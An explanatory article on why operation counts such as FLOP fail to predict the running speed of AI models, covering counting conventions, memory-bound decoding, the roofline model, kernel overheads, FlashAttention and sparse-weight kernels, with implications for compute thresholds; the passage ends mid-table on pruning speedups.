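# Why operation counts do not predict the speed of AI models, and what this means for compute thresholds

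## What operation counts and clock times measure

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic, nearly all of it multiplication and addition. Anyone who knows a model's design can work out how many of these operations it needs. Researchers, chip makers and legislators use this count to describe how much computing a model takes. Many people also treat it as a measure of speed, reasoning that half the arithmetic should take half the time.

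Cutting a model's operations often does not reduce its running time proportionally. *WiSparse* (Chen, Meng et al., 2026) tested a way of skipping the less important arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The method cut the operations by 46%, from 1.92 trillion to 1.03 trillion. If running time had fallen by the same percentage, the model would have run 86% faster. On a single Nvidia H20 chip, it ran 17% faster, producing 179.9 tokens (word fragments) per second, up from 153.5 for the full model.

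### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for values with a fractional part. A multiply-accumulate, or MAC, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Some papers instead use MAC to mean memory access cost, as Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues point out in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021).

A MAC normally counts as two FLOP, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. But many chips perform both in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, so some people count the pair as one. This disagreement predates deep learning. Golub and Van Loan's textbook *Matrix Computations* counted the pair as one flop in its first edition and as two from its second edition of 1989. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers, the programs that tally a model's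 operations, still report a multiply-add as one FLOP, while chip specifications usually count two.

Suppose an image classifier needs 4 billion MACs per picture. One paper counts each MAC as one operation and reports 4 billion FLOP, while another counts it as two and reports 8 billion. A reader who compares the first paper's figure with the second paper's figure for a rival model will think the classifier needs half as many operations, relative to the rival, as it does. Dividing 4 billion by a chip's advertised speed, which counts each MAC as two operations, also gives a predicted time that is half what it should be.

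FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate. The spelling of the abbreviation doesn't reliably show whether an author means the rate or a count of operations. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, for example, uses "FLOPS" for a count. A chip's peak performance is the highest FLOP/s it could reach in theory, as specified by its maker. Real programs fall short of this peak, and utilisation is the fraction of it they achieve. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s that sustains 400 trillion is running at 40% utilisation.

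Clock time also comes in two forms. Latency is the time from a request to its result. Throughput is the number of results, or tokens, a system produces per second across all the requests it is serving. Dehghani and colleagues consider a system that processes a batch of 100 examples in one second. Its throughput is 100 examples per second, but its latency is one second, because no result arrives sooner.

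### Counting one matrix multiplication

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. For example, a matrix with the rows (2, 1, 3) and (0, 4, 1) can be multiplied by a matrix with the columns (1, 2, 4) and (5, 0, 1). The first entry of the result combines the first row with the first column, and calculating 2×1 + 1×2 + 3×4 = 16 takes three MACs. The result has four entries, so the whole product takes 12 MACs, or 24 FLOP.

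Strictly, there are only 20 operations, because the first product in each sum has nothing to be added to. The convention ignores this difference, which is negligible when sums have thousands of terms. Zeros matter more. Four of the 12 multiplications above include a zero and contribute nothing to the answer. Counting only the useful work gives 8 MACs, but a chip running the ordinary program still performs all 12.

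Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix produces m × n entries, each of which takes k MACs, so the whole multiplication takes m × k × n MACs, or 2 × m × k × n FLOP. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, recommends keeping the 2 because chip makers' specifications include it. One of NVIDIA's example multiplications, with dimensions of 8,192, 128 and 8,192, takes 8.6 billion MACs, or 17.2 billion FLOP.

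### Two FLOP per parameter to run, six to train

The same formula gives a shortcut for whole language models. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. These layers consist mostly of matrices of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights make up almost all of a model's parameters, and a dense transformer uses every weight for every token.

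One token enters a matrix as a single row of numbers, so m is 1 and a k × n weight matrix takes k × n MACs, which is one MAC, or two FLOP, per weight. Across all its matrices, a model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this rule but describes the 2N as "add-multiply operations". The 2 already covers the addition and the multiplication, so a reader who takes the phrase literally will double the figure again.

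For Llama-3.1-8B, the rule gives about 15 billion FLOP per token. Of the model's 8 billion parameters, roughly 7.5 billion take part in matrix multiplications; the rest form a table in which the model looks up its input tokens. At 15 billion FLOP per token, the 1.92 trillion FLOP in the opening example corresponds to 128 tokens, but the speed test of Chen and colleagues generated 200. The count and the timing apparently cover runs of different lengths. This does not affect the percentages, but dividing one published figure by the other would give a meaningless FLOP/s value.

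Training costs more because the model has to learn from its errors. After the forward pass, which produces a prediction, a backward pass works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, the score for how wrong the prediction was. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the cost as follows. Write the forward step as C = AB, where A holds the numbers for m tokens and B holds k × n weights. The backward pass needs two products:

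- Aᵀ × (change in loss per change in C), which gives the correction for the weights. This multiplies a k-by-m matrix by an m-by-n matrix and costs 2 × m × k × n FLOP.
- (change in loss per change in C) × Bᵀ, which gives the signal that the layer before needs for its own corrections. This multiplies an m-by-n matrix by an n-by-k matrix and again costs 2 × m × k × n FLOP.

Each of the two backward steps takes as many operations as the forward step, so training takes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A full training run therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats.

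For example, the standard schedule in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments ran for 250,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 131 billion tokens in total. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the rule gives 6 × 1.5 billion × 131 billion, or about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The largest omission from both rules is usually attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention multiplies numbers that the model has computed from the text, not stored weights, so its operation count grows with the length of the text while the parameter count stays fixed. Kaplan and colleagues write the forward operations per token as 2N plus 2 × layers × context × width, where context is the number of tokens in view and width is how many numbers represent each token. In their standard design N equals 12 × layers × width², so attention adds context / (12 × width) as a fraction of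 2N. This is about 5% for a model 1,600 wide that reads 1,024 tokens, and they dropped the term. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also dropped it, on the grounds that attention typically accounted for less than 10% of the total.

Contexts have since grown far longer. At 131,072 tokens, the same 1,600-wide model would use nearly seven times as many operations on attention as on everything the 2N rule covers. In wider models, attention matches the rest only at longer contexts. How To Scale Your Model puts that point at a context of eight times the width, or about 64,000 tokens for a model 8,000 wide. Kaplan and colleagues put it at twelve times the width. The multiples differ partly because the textbook assumes layers with a third more weights, and partly because it counts every pair of tokens. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, counts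 half the pairs because a token can attend only to the ones before it, so counts of attention operations can differ by a factor of two.

The smaller terms that the rule leaves out matter mainly in small models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a term for the final step, in which the model scores every entry in its vocabulary, and shows that this term and the attention term both shrink relative to 2N as models of fixed proportions grow. The factor of 6 is also correct only if the training program computes everything once. To save memory, many programs discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds operations the rule doesn't count. In a model that sends each token through only some of its weights, N has to be the number of weights a token uses.

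### Prefill, decode and batching

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt. Every prompt token is available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel, and the model produces its first output token at the end of this pass. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before, and the whole model runs again for each token. Serving software stores the intermediate results that attention needs from earlier tokens, called keys and values, in a KV cache, so that the model does not have to reprocess the prompt at every step. For a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, How To Scale Your Model puts the cache's size at 8 GiB for one context of about 8,000 tokens, even at one byte per number.

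According to *L19 inference*, a 2026 Princeton lecture, the prefill phase determines how long a user waits for the first token, and the decode phase determines the time between tokens.

By the 2N rule, a token takes the same number of operations whether the model is processing a prompt (prefill) or generating an answer (decode). Llama-3.1-8B needs about 15 trillion FLOP to process a 1,000-token prompt and another 15 trillion to generate a 1,000-token answer. But it can process the prompt in one pass, while generating the answer takes about a thousand passes, one after another. Gschwind, in *AI*, an article on running models, calls one-token-at-a-time decoding "woefully inefficient". The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt during prefill, but for only one token during decode. The speed test with Llama used a five-token prompt and a 200-token output, so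 it measured almost pure decode.

Batching recovers some of the lost efficiency. The system processes requests from several users together, so that each step produces a token for every user. Emer and Sze show in *Memory and Evaluation Metrics* (2026), a lecture at MIT, that a batch turns the multiplication of a matrix by a single vector into a multiplication of two matrices. The FLOP per token do not change, but each weight the chip reads now serves the whole batch, so throughput rises. But every user still has a separate KV cache, which the chip has to read for that user alone, according to *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the chip research institute imec. Larger batches can also make each user wait longer, so an operator has to trade throughput against latency. Two services could run the same model, with identical FLOP per token, and differ widely in throughput and latency.

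### Why people count operations anyway

Measured speed depends on the whole system running the model. Dehghani and colleagues list the chip, the software framework and even programming skill among the things that affect it, so two laboratories timing the same model can get different answers without either making a mistake. A theoretical FLOP count requires no hardware. Anyone with the model's dimensions can reproduce it, provided they settle the conventions first, and it will still hold when today's chips are obsolete. A developer can also compute it in advance, as 6 × N × D, before buying any chips. Dehghani and colleagues found FLOP to be the most common cost indicator in many research papers, especially in computer vision.

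An operation count leaves out which operations have to wait for others and how long the chip spends fetching data. Emer and Sze caution their students that the number of operations does not translate directly into latency or throughput. The running time is the count divided by the FLOP/s that the system actually sustains. At a sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the training run of 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP worked out above would take just under 14 days. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were instead the hardware's peak and utilisation were 40%, the run would take nearly 35 days. The utilisation figure has to come from measurement or from experience with similar runs.

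Operation counts can also help predict how good a model will become, regardless of how long training takes. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, by about 11% for each tenfold increase when the developer chooses the model size and the amount of data well. This finding would hold even if every chip ran at half the speed, so evidence that operation counts don't predict time is not evidence that they don't predict capability.

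The distinction between operation counts and clock times matters for public policy because three kinds of rule use compute figures: thresholds on the operations used to train a model, limits on the chips that companies may sell or export, and budgets for running trained models.

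## Why memory traffic and fixed overheads break the link between operations and time

A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. A large model's weights do not fit beside those units, so they are stored in a separate memory and must be loaded on each pass through the model. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 989 trillion FLOP/s on dense matrices of 16-bit numbers, while its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A 16-bit number occupies two bytes, so the chip could perform nearly 600 operations in the time one number takes to arrive. If a program performs fewer operations than that on each number it loads, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

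### The roofline bound

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte of memory traffic. Williams, Waterman and Patterson used it in 2009 to build the roofline model, which sets a lower limit on running time:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. A program's minimum running time is the larger of its arithmetic time and its data-transfer time, not their sum, because a good program fetches the next numbers while it works on the current ones. The two times are equal when the program's intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved, equals the chip's peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. Engineers call this value the ridge point. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts the H100's ridge point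 at about 295 FLOP per byte. Work with an intensity above the ridge point is compute-bound, and work below it is memory-bound.

For memory-bound work, the operation count drops out of the formula for running time. *Searching for Fast Model Families on Datacenter Accelerators*, a 2021 Google study by Li, Tan and colleagues, gives running time as W ÷ C, where W is the number of operations and C is the rate at which the chip performs them. Below the ridge point, C is at most the intensity times the memory bandwidth, b. Intensity is W ÷ Q, where Q is the number of bytes moved to or from memory. At that limit, the time is W ÷ (W ÷ Q × b), which simplifies to Q ÷ b, so halving W doesn't shorten it unless Q falls too.

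### One model on one chip

The table applies the bound to a model with 8 billion parameters running on an H100. Each parameter takes two bytes, and the model's layers have the same dimensions as those of Llama-3-8B.

| Task | Operations (trillion FLOP) | Time for arithmetic at peak | Memory traffic | Time to move the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 user, negligible context | 0.016 | 0.016 ms | 16 GB | 4.8 ms |
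| Decode, 295 users, negligible context | 4.7 | 4.8 ms | 16 GB | 4.8 ms |
| Decode, 32 users, 8,192 tokens of context each | 0.65 | 0.66 ms | 50 GB | 15 ms |
| Prefill, one prompt of 4,096 tokens | 70 | 71 ms | 17 GB | 4.9 ms |

Producing one token for one user takes 2 × 8 billion = 16 billion FLOP, which the chip can do in 0.016 ms at its peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. The weights occupy 8 billion × 2 = 16 billion bytes, which take 4.8 ms to read from memory. The step therefore lasts at least 4.8 ms, and the arithmetic units work for about 0.3% of that time. A chip with twice the peak performance and the same memory would not produce the token any sooner.

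Serving more users at once adds very little time at first. The whole batch shares each weight the chip reads, so the reading time stays at 4.8 ms while the arithmetic time grows by 0.016 ms per user. A batch of 100 needs 100 times the operations of a single user but, by this bound, takes no more time. The arithmetic time equals the reading time at about 295 users. This matches the ridge point because each two-byte weight is used in two FLOP per user, so the intensity equals the number of users. The crossover differs between chips. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives a ridge point of 214 for the H100 NVL, a variant with slower arithmetic and faster memory.

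The chip also reads the KV cache at every step, which the calculation so far leaves out. Singh gives the cache's size per token of context as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where a key-value head is one of the parallel sets of keys and values in a layer. For Llama-3-8B this is 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 131,072 bytes, so a user with 8,192 tokens of context has a cache of about 1.1 GB. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the memory traffic of a decode step as one read of the weights plus one read of each user's cache. With 32 such users, the caches total 34 GB, more than twice the size of the weights. Doubling the context of all 32 users from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens raises the operation count by 12% and the minimum time per step by 52%.

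With contexts this long, there is no crossover at 295 users or at any other number. Llama-3-8B performs 4 FLOP for each byte of cache it reads, and this ratio does not improve with more users, because each has a separate cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that memory bandwidth limits attention during generation at any batch size. As users are added, the ratio for the whole step approaches a ceiling of 4 + 122,000 ÷ (tokens of context per user), which is 19 FLOP per byte at 8,192 tokens. A larger batch could make the whole step compute-bound on an H100 only with contexts shorter than about 420 tokens.

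A model that needs fewer operations per token can have a larger cache. By Singh's figures, Llama-2-13B stores 0.82 MB per token of context and Llama-3-70B stores 0.33 MB, because Llama-3-70B shares its keys and values among groups of attention heads. Llama-2-13B therefore reads two and a half times as much cached data for every token of context, even though it needs less than a fifth of the operations per token.

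In prefill, by contrast, each weight the chip reads serves every token in the prompt. With a 4,096-token prompt, the intensity is more than ten times the ridge point, so memory traffic hardly affects the time. A prompt half as long takes about half the time, in line with its operation count. The full prompt takes 70 trillion FLOP, about 66 trillion for the weights and the rest for attention if each token attends only to earlier ones. Generating 4,096 tokens for one user takes the same number of FLOP, but by the roofline bound it takes at least 20 seconds, compared with 71 ms for the prompt.

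### How close real chips come to the bound

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed one-user decoding for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips. For Llama-3.1-8B with 2,048 tokens of context, reading the weights and cache at full bandwidth would take 78% of the measured time on the L4, a cheaper chip with slow memory, but only 30% on the H100. These percentages imply about 70 ms per token on the L4 and 16 ms on the H100. The H100 was therefore only about four times as fast, although its memory is 11 times as fast.

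On the L4, where memory traffic accounts for most of the time, Chen also compressed the weights of another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, from 16 bits to about 4. The model performs the same multiplications, but the minimum time for memory traffic drops from 51 ms to 13 ms. With ExLlamaV2, software whose kernels suit the L4, the measured time per step fell from 62.3 ms to 17.4 ms. Two other programs reduced it only to 45.2 ms and 59.4 ms. The slower of these, bitsandbytes, expands the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, which adds memory traffic.

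Software can add traffic in less obvious ways. Chen ran Qwen-2.5-7B on the H100 with four users and lengthened their contexts from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. By the formulas above, this requires a little over a third more operations and about a fifth more traffic, but the step took 3.7 times as long. Peak memory use rose from 23 GB to 79 GB, although the caches grew by only about 3 GB, so the software was probably making and moving extra copies.

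*Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* also found a mismatch between traffic and time. Its method reduces traffic by reading only about 12% of the cache at each step. Of the three models tested, the one whose cache makes up the smallest share of traffic gained the most, although it should have gained the least based on traffic alone.

### Launching kernels

On the H100, some of the unexplained time is spent starting the work. A chip runs a model as a sequence of kernels, each carrying out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The computer's CPU normally launches them one at a time, and the software framework, usually PyTorch, adds bookkeeping to each launch. Decoding consists of many short kernels, and *Foundry* (2026) points out that launching them can take up a significant part of the latency. A faster chip runs each kernel in less time but doesn't shorten the launches.

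CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature, records a sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single launch. Chen tested it with Qwen-2.5-7B and one user, in ten separate sessions on the H100. The average step time fell from 14.83 ms to 11.78 ms, although the kernels and their arithmetic stayed the same. On the L4, where each kernel takes much longer, the step became only 3% faster.

Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to launch overhead, but the experiment supports only part of that explanation. Memory traffic alone takes at least about 4.6 ms for this model. The measured time was about 10 ms longer, and replaying the graph removed 3 ms of that. The other 7 ms must have another cause, perhaps kernels too small to use the full memory bandwidth.

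Replaying recorded graphs can also add unnecessary arithmetic. A graph works only for the sizes it was recorded for, so serving programs record graphs for a few batch sizes and pad smaller batches up to the next one. If a program has graphs for four and eight users, it runs a batch of five as eight, and the chip does 60% more arithmetic than necessary. According to *CoRun* (2026), this is often faster than launching the kernels individually. Prompt lengths vary too much for this approach, so serving programs commonly launch prefill kernels one by one.

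Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Framework Tax* that when launch overhead sets the running time, a chip can do much more arithmetic without taking longer. They ran BERT, a language model often used to classify text, in PyTorch on an Nvidia RTX-8000, which predates the current generation of chips. One input of 128 tokens took 13.6 ms. Four such inputs together took 13.4 ms, and so did one input of 512 tokens. A version of BERT with layers twice as wide, which require roughly four times the operations, also took 13.4 ms. In each case the chip did the extra arithmetic in time it would otherwise have spent waiting for the CPU.

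Under these conditions, a design that saves operations by adding kernels can be slower. Funnel Transformer, a variant of BERT, shortens its internal representation of the text every few layers and needs 42% fewer MACs for similar accuracy. But the shortening steps add kernels, and Fernandez and colleagues found that the model ran more slowly than BERT even with large batches. It was 33% faster in training, however. They also found that BERT processed a single input more slowly on an A100 than on the older V100, even though the A100 has 2.75 times the peak performance.

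Launch overhead matters much less when each kernel does more work. Fernandez and colleagues saw very little difference between frameworks with batches of more than 16 inputs.

### Keeping intermediate results on the chip

Separate kernels create memory traffic as well as launches. Each one writes its result to memory, and the next one reads it back. Operator fusion combines several operations into one kernel so that the intermediate results can stay on the chip, without changing the operation count.

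In *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference*, Jangda, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of fusing kernels for a step that most current language models contain. In this step, the model multiplies its input by two weight matrices, applies a simple function to one of the results, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. PyTorch uses separate kernels for the matrix multiplications and the work that follows. Jangda and colleagues fused these kernels and timed both versions on an H100, using the matrix sizes of four Qwen-2.5 models.

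| Matrix sizes from | Tokens | Intensity before fusion (FLOP per byte) | Intensity after fusion | Speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 256 | 147 | 219 | 2.47× |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 4,096 | 319 | 1,107 | 2.15× |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 256 | 237 | 251 | 1.25× |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 4,096 | 1,766 | 3,105 | 0.99× |

For the largest model with 4,096 tokens, fusion removed a lot of memory traffic but saved no time, because the step was already far above the ridge point of 295. For the smallest model with 256 tokens, the step was memory-bound, so fusion made it run about two and a half times as fast.

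In the second row, fusion more than doubled the step's speed even though the unfused step, at 319 FLOP per byte, was slightly above the ridge point. This is possible because 319 is an average over kernels that run one after another. The matrix multiplications perform many operations per byte, but the entry-by-entry work performs hardly any and is memory-bound on its own. The roofline bound therefore has to be calculated for each kernel separately. These timings are for one step in isolation, and a whole model would gain less because it has other work to do.

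Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, came to a similar conclusion when they tested kernels that seven language models had written for Nvidia's H200. On 100 single-operation problems, kernels from the best-performing model, GPT-5.5, needed less memory than PyTorch's on 82 and ran faster on 52. Zhang and colleagues explain that saving memory shortens running time only for memory-bound work. Their evidence is less direct than the fusion timings, because they measured how much memory a kernel reserved, not how many bytes it moved.

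### FlashAttention: more operations in less time

For a text of N tokens, each attention head in a model produces an N-by-N table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. The standard program writes this table to memory, reads it back to convert the scores into proportions, writes the proportions to memory, and reads them again to combine the values. With 4,096 tokens and 128 numbers per token in each head, the table has 16.8 million entries, 32 times as many as each of the three inputs (the queries, the keys and the values).

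*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a program that works through the table in tiles. Each tile fits in the fast memory on the chip, and running totals let the program combine the tiles into the exact result without writing out the full table.

The backward pass of training uses the scores again. The standard program keeps them in memory, while FlashAttention recomputes them from the queries and keys. FlashAttention therefore performs more FLOP but finishes much sooner, because it moves far less data.

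In the paper, the traffic of standard attention is proportional to Nd + N², where d is the number of values per token in each head. The traffic of FlashAttention is proportional to N²d² ÷ M, where M is how many numbers the fast memory holds. Each of the H100's 132 processing units has up to 228 KB of this memory, enough for about 117,000 16-bit numbers. With d at 128, d² ÷ M is about 0.14, so the traffic would fall to roughly a seventh if the constants in the two formulas were equal. The paper also proves that no exact method can improve on this rate of growth for every size of fast memory. A survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), puts the resulting speed at two to three times that of standard PyTorch attention.

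FlashAttention's speedup depends on avoiding the memory traffic from a large table of attention scores. When a model decodes for one user, each head produces only one new row of scores at each step, so there is little traffic to save. For this task on an H100, Chen timed FlashAttention-3, a later version, at 79 microseconds per layer, compared with 36 for PyTorch's default attention.

### Models with fewer operations that run more slowly

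Designers of image classifiers spent years reducing operation counts, often by splitting one large step into smaller ones. An ordinary convolution slides a small filter across an image and mixes all the image's channels (the sets of numbers that describe each point) in one step. A depthwise separable convolution filters each channel separately, then mixes them. With 128 channels and a 3-by-3 filter, the split version needs 8.4 times fewer MACs, according to the formulas in Li and colleagues' study. But the filtered result must be written to memory and read back before the mixing, which doubles the traffic in image data.

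EfficientNet, a family of classifiers with very low operation counts, relies on split convolutions. Li and colleagues used an automated search to find a faster design, measuring each candidate's latency on real chips and allowing ordinary convolutions where they helped. The search produced EfficientNet-X-B0, which matches EfficientNet-B0's 77.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, but needs 0.91 billion MACs per image instead of 0.39 billion. On Google's TPUv3 chip, it processed 128 images in 8.71 ms, while EfficientNet-B0 took 13.4 ms. On Nvidia's V100, the times were 22.5 ms and 38.1 ms. Dividing each model's operations by its intensity shows that the faster model moves 28% fewer bytes, despite performing 2.3 times as many operations.

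The number of bytes a model moves is also an imperfect predictor of its speed. By the same calculation, another classifier in the study, RegNetY-800MF, moves about three times as many bytes as EfficientNet-B0. It took 3.4 times as long on the TPU but was slightly faster on the V100. A likely reason is that Nvidia's software at the time could fuse ReLU, a simple function, into a convolution but could not fuse swish, the function in EfficientNet.

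Missing software or hardware support can affect running time far more than the number of operations or memory accesses. *To Bridge Neural Network Design and Real-World Performance* (Tang, Han and colleagues, 2021) timed the building blocks of image classifiers on seven processors for phones and other small devices. One test added a squeeze-and-excitation block, which rescales each channel according to its average value, to a block from the classifier MobileNetV2. This increased operations by 1.4% and memory accesses by 64%. Running time barely changed on a phone's CPU, but it rose about threefold on the same phone's graphics processor, 15-fold on the Kendryte KPU and 51-fold on Google's Edge TPU.

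The makers of these chips designed them mainly for convolutions. The KPU cannot perform the averaging or the rescaling, so a slow general-purpose processor has to do both. Google has not published the Edge TPU's design, which makes the 51-fold increase harder to explain in detail, but its engineers also describe the block as a poor fit for the chip.

Which of two whole models runs faster also depends on the hardware, for similar reasons. MobileNetV3 needs 27% fewer operations than MobileNetV2, but Tang and colleagues found it 25% faster on a phone's CPU and 71% slower on Intel's Movidius chip.

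They also found that running time tends to rise in steps, because arithmetic units work on blocks of a fixed size and the software pads the last block. On a Qualcomm signal processor, each step was 64 output channels wide. If the steps fall at multiples of 64, going from 193 channels to 256 adds about a third more operations without increasing the running time, while adding a 257th channel increases the time as much as adding 64 would.

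Dehghani and colleagues examined how model rankings change with the measure used. They compared language models on 64 TPUv3 chips. Universal Transformer applies the same weights in every layer, so it looks good for its number of parameters but poor for its number of operations. Switch Transformer sends each token through only some of its weights, so it looks good for its operations and speed but poor for its number of parameters. In a comparison of image classifiers, EfficientNets had the best accuracy for a given number of operations, while Swin Transformers had the best accuracy for a given throughput on a V100.

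The order in which operations have to run can also change how models rank. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer image model with a shallower, wider one that had a similar operation count. The deep model was clearly better on accuracy per operation, but it lost that clear lead when judged by time per image, because its layers have to run one after another, while a chip can do much of the work within a wide layer in parallel.

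### When operation counts do predict time

An operation count predicts time well when each of the main kernels performs enough arithmetic per byte moved to stay above the ridge point and runs long enough to hide its launch overhead. Processing long prompts and training with large batches usually meet both conditions.

Even then, utilisation varies. In tests by Jangda and colleagues with 4,096 tokens, PyTorch's unfused kernels reached 65% of the H100's peak with the largest model's matrices and 37% with the smallest's. The mix of operations also affects speed. Fernandez and colleagues found that FLOP predicted latency poorly even for large batches, because the split convolutions in models for phones took much longer per FLOP than ordinary matrix multiplications.

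Operation counts predict time more reliably within one family of models. Dehghani and colleagues timed one Vision Transformer design at four patch sizes. The model cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so larger patches mean fewer tokens. From the smallest patches to the largest, the operations per image fell from 78.5 billion to 0.93 billion, a factor of 84, and the time fell from 7.17 ms to 0.11 ms, a factor of 65. A prediction from the operation count alone would have been wrong by less than a third over that range. Their comparison of deep and wide models shows that such predictions can fail even within a family if the number of layers changes.

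Operation counts can also rank models by speed correctly when arithmetic takes almost none of the time. When a chip decodes for one user with a dense model in 16-bit numbers, it performs about one FLOP per byte of weights, whatever the model's size. A model with half the parameters needs half the operations and half the memory traffic, so it takes about half as long if launch overhead is small. The operation count predicts this only because it is proportional to the bytes read. That proportion changes if a program skips multiplications by zero but still reads the zeros from memory, because the operation count falls while the memory traffic stays the same.

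## Sparse weights and the kernels that can skip them

Pruning a model means setting its least important weights to zero, and the share of zeros is its sparsity. At 50% sparsity, half of the MACs multiply by zero. Studies of pruning often report the FLOP saved instead of a measured time, which Hu, Wu and colleagues set out to correct in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026).

An ordinary kernel, which engineers call dense, still performs the multiplications by zero. Macko and Boža (2025), in *MACKO*, pruned Meta's Llama2-7B to eight sparsity levels between 20% and 90% and ran each version with dense kernels on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The model produced about 66.5 tokens per second at every level. Its weights always took up 13.59 GB, because a stored zero takes as much space as any other number. Saving time or memory requires a sparse kernel, which stores and multiplies only the remaining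 weights.

### What a sparse kernel has to do

In a dense kernel, a weight's place in memory determines which input it is multiplied by, so the 500th weight in a row goes with the 500th input. Once the zeros are removed, the kernel needs a record of where each remaining weight belongs. A common format, compressed sparse row, stores the remaining values, their column numbers and where each row begins. If the only nonzero weights in a row of 16 are 0.5 in column 3 and 0.2 in column 11, the format stores the values (0.5, 0.2) and the columns (3, 11). The kernel then fetches the 3rd and 11th inputs and computes two products instead of 16.

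The column numbers take up memory, and the chip has to read them along with the values. The inputs are also harder to fetch, because Nvidia chips load memory in 128-byte pieces, and a kernel that needs only one two-byte input from a piece wastes the rest. Rows with many remaining weights take longer than rows with few, so some threads are idle unless the kernel divides the work evenly.

The largest obstacle is often that tensor cores, which provide most of a modern Nvidia chip's peak performance, multiply small, regular blocks of numbers and cannot work from a list of scattered ones. A sparse kernel can use the chip's slower general-purpose cores instead, or it can load the compressed weights, rebuild dense blocks on the chip and pass these to the tensor cores, zeros included. The second method, used by *Flash-LLM* (2023), reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. According to *Unified Static-Dynamic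 Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), at the moderate sparsity of pruned language models, the overhead of storing the positions of the nonzero weights and of irregular memory access often exceeds the saving in computation.

### How many bytes the positions take

If a program removes half of the weights from a 16-bit matrix, the remaining values take 8 bits per original weight. A 16-bit column number for each remaining value takes another 8 bits per original weight. The total is 16 bits, the same as before, so removing half of the weights has saved no memory at all. In general, the sparse matrix takes up this fraction of the dense one:

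share of weights remaining × (16 + bits per position) ÷ 16

A bitmask is more compact, using one bit per original weight to mark whether the weight is zero, so its size doesn't depend on the sparsity. The MACKO format instead stores the distance from one remaining weight to the next in 4 bits, enough for distances up to 16. For weights in columns 3, 7 and 30, the distances are 3, 4 and 23. Since a distance of 23 doesn't fit in 4 bits, the format stores an extra zero in column 23 and records the distances 3, 4, 16 and 7. The table gives the size of each format relative to the dense matrix, using Macko and Boža's formulas and assuming randomly scattered zeros.

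| How the format records positions | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit column numbers | 150% | 90% | 30% |
| 16-bit column numbers | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 4-bit distances (MACKO) | 63% | 38% | 15% |
| Bitmask | 56% | 36% | 16% |

The positions of the remaining weights take up a larger share of the memory when each value is stored in fewer bits. With 4-bit values at 50% sparsity, the remaining values take an average of 2 bits per original weight and the bitmask that records their positions takes 1 more, so removing half of the weights saves only a quarter of the memory.

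### Scattered zeros

Unstructured pruning removes the least important weights wherever they are. This does the least damage for a given sparsity, but language models can still lose only a moderate share of their weights. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wanda, a widely used pruning method, raised the perplexity of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 5.47 to 7.79 at 50% sparsity, to 15.3 at 60% and to 214.9 at 70%. Without retraining, then, the practical limit is around 50%, where the MAC count implies a twofold speedup.

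A compact format can deliver much of that in memory-bound decoding. Macko and Boža had Llama2-7B generate 100 tokens from an empty prompt on the RTX 4090, this time with their sparse kernel.

| Sparsity | Speedup promised by the MAC count | Dense size ÷ sparse size | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 0.99 | 1.00× |
| 30% | 1.43× | 1.13 | 1.11× |
| 50% | 2.00× | 1.53 | 1.48× |
| 70% | 3.33× | 2.42 | 2.27× |
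| 90% | 10.0× | 5.09 | 3.84× |

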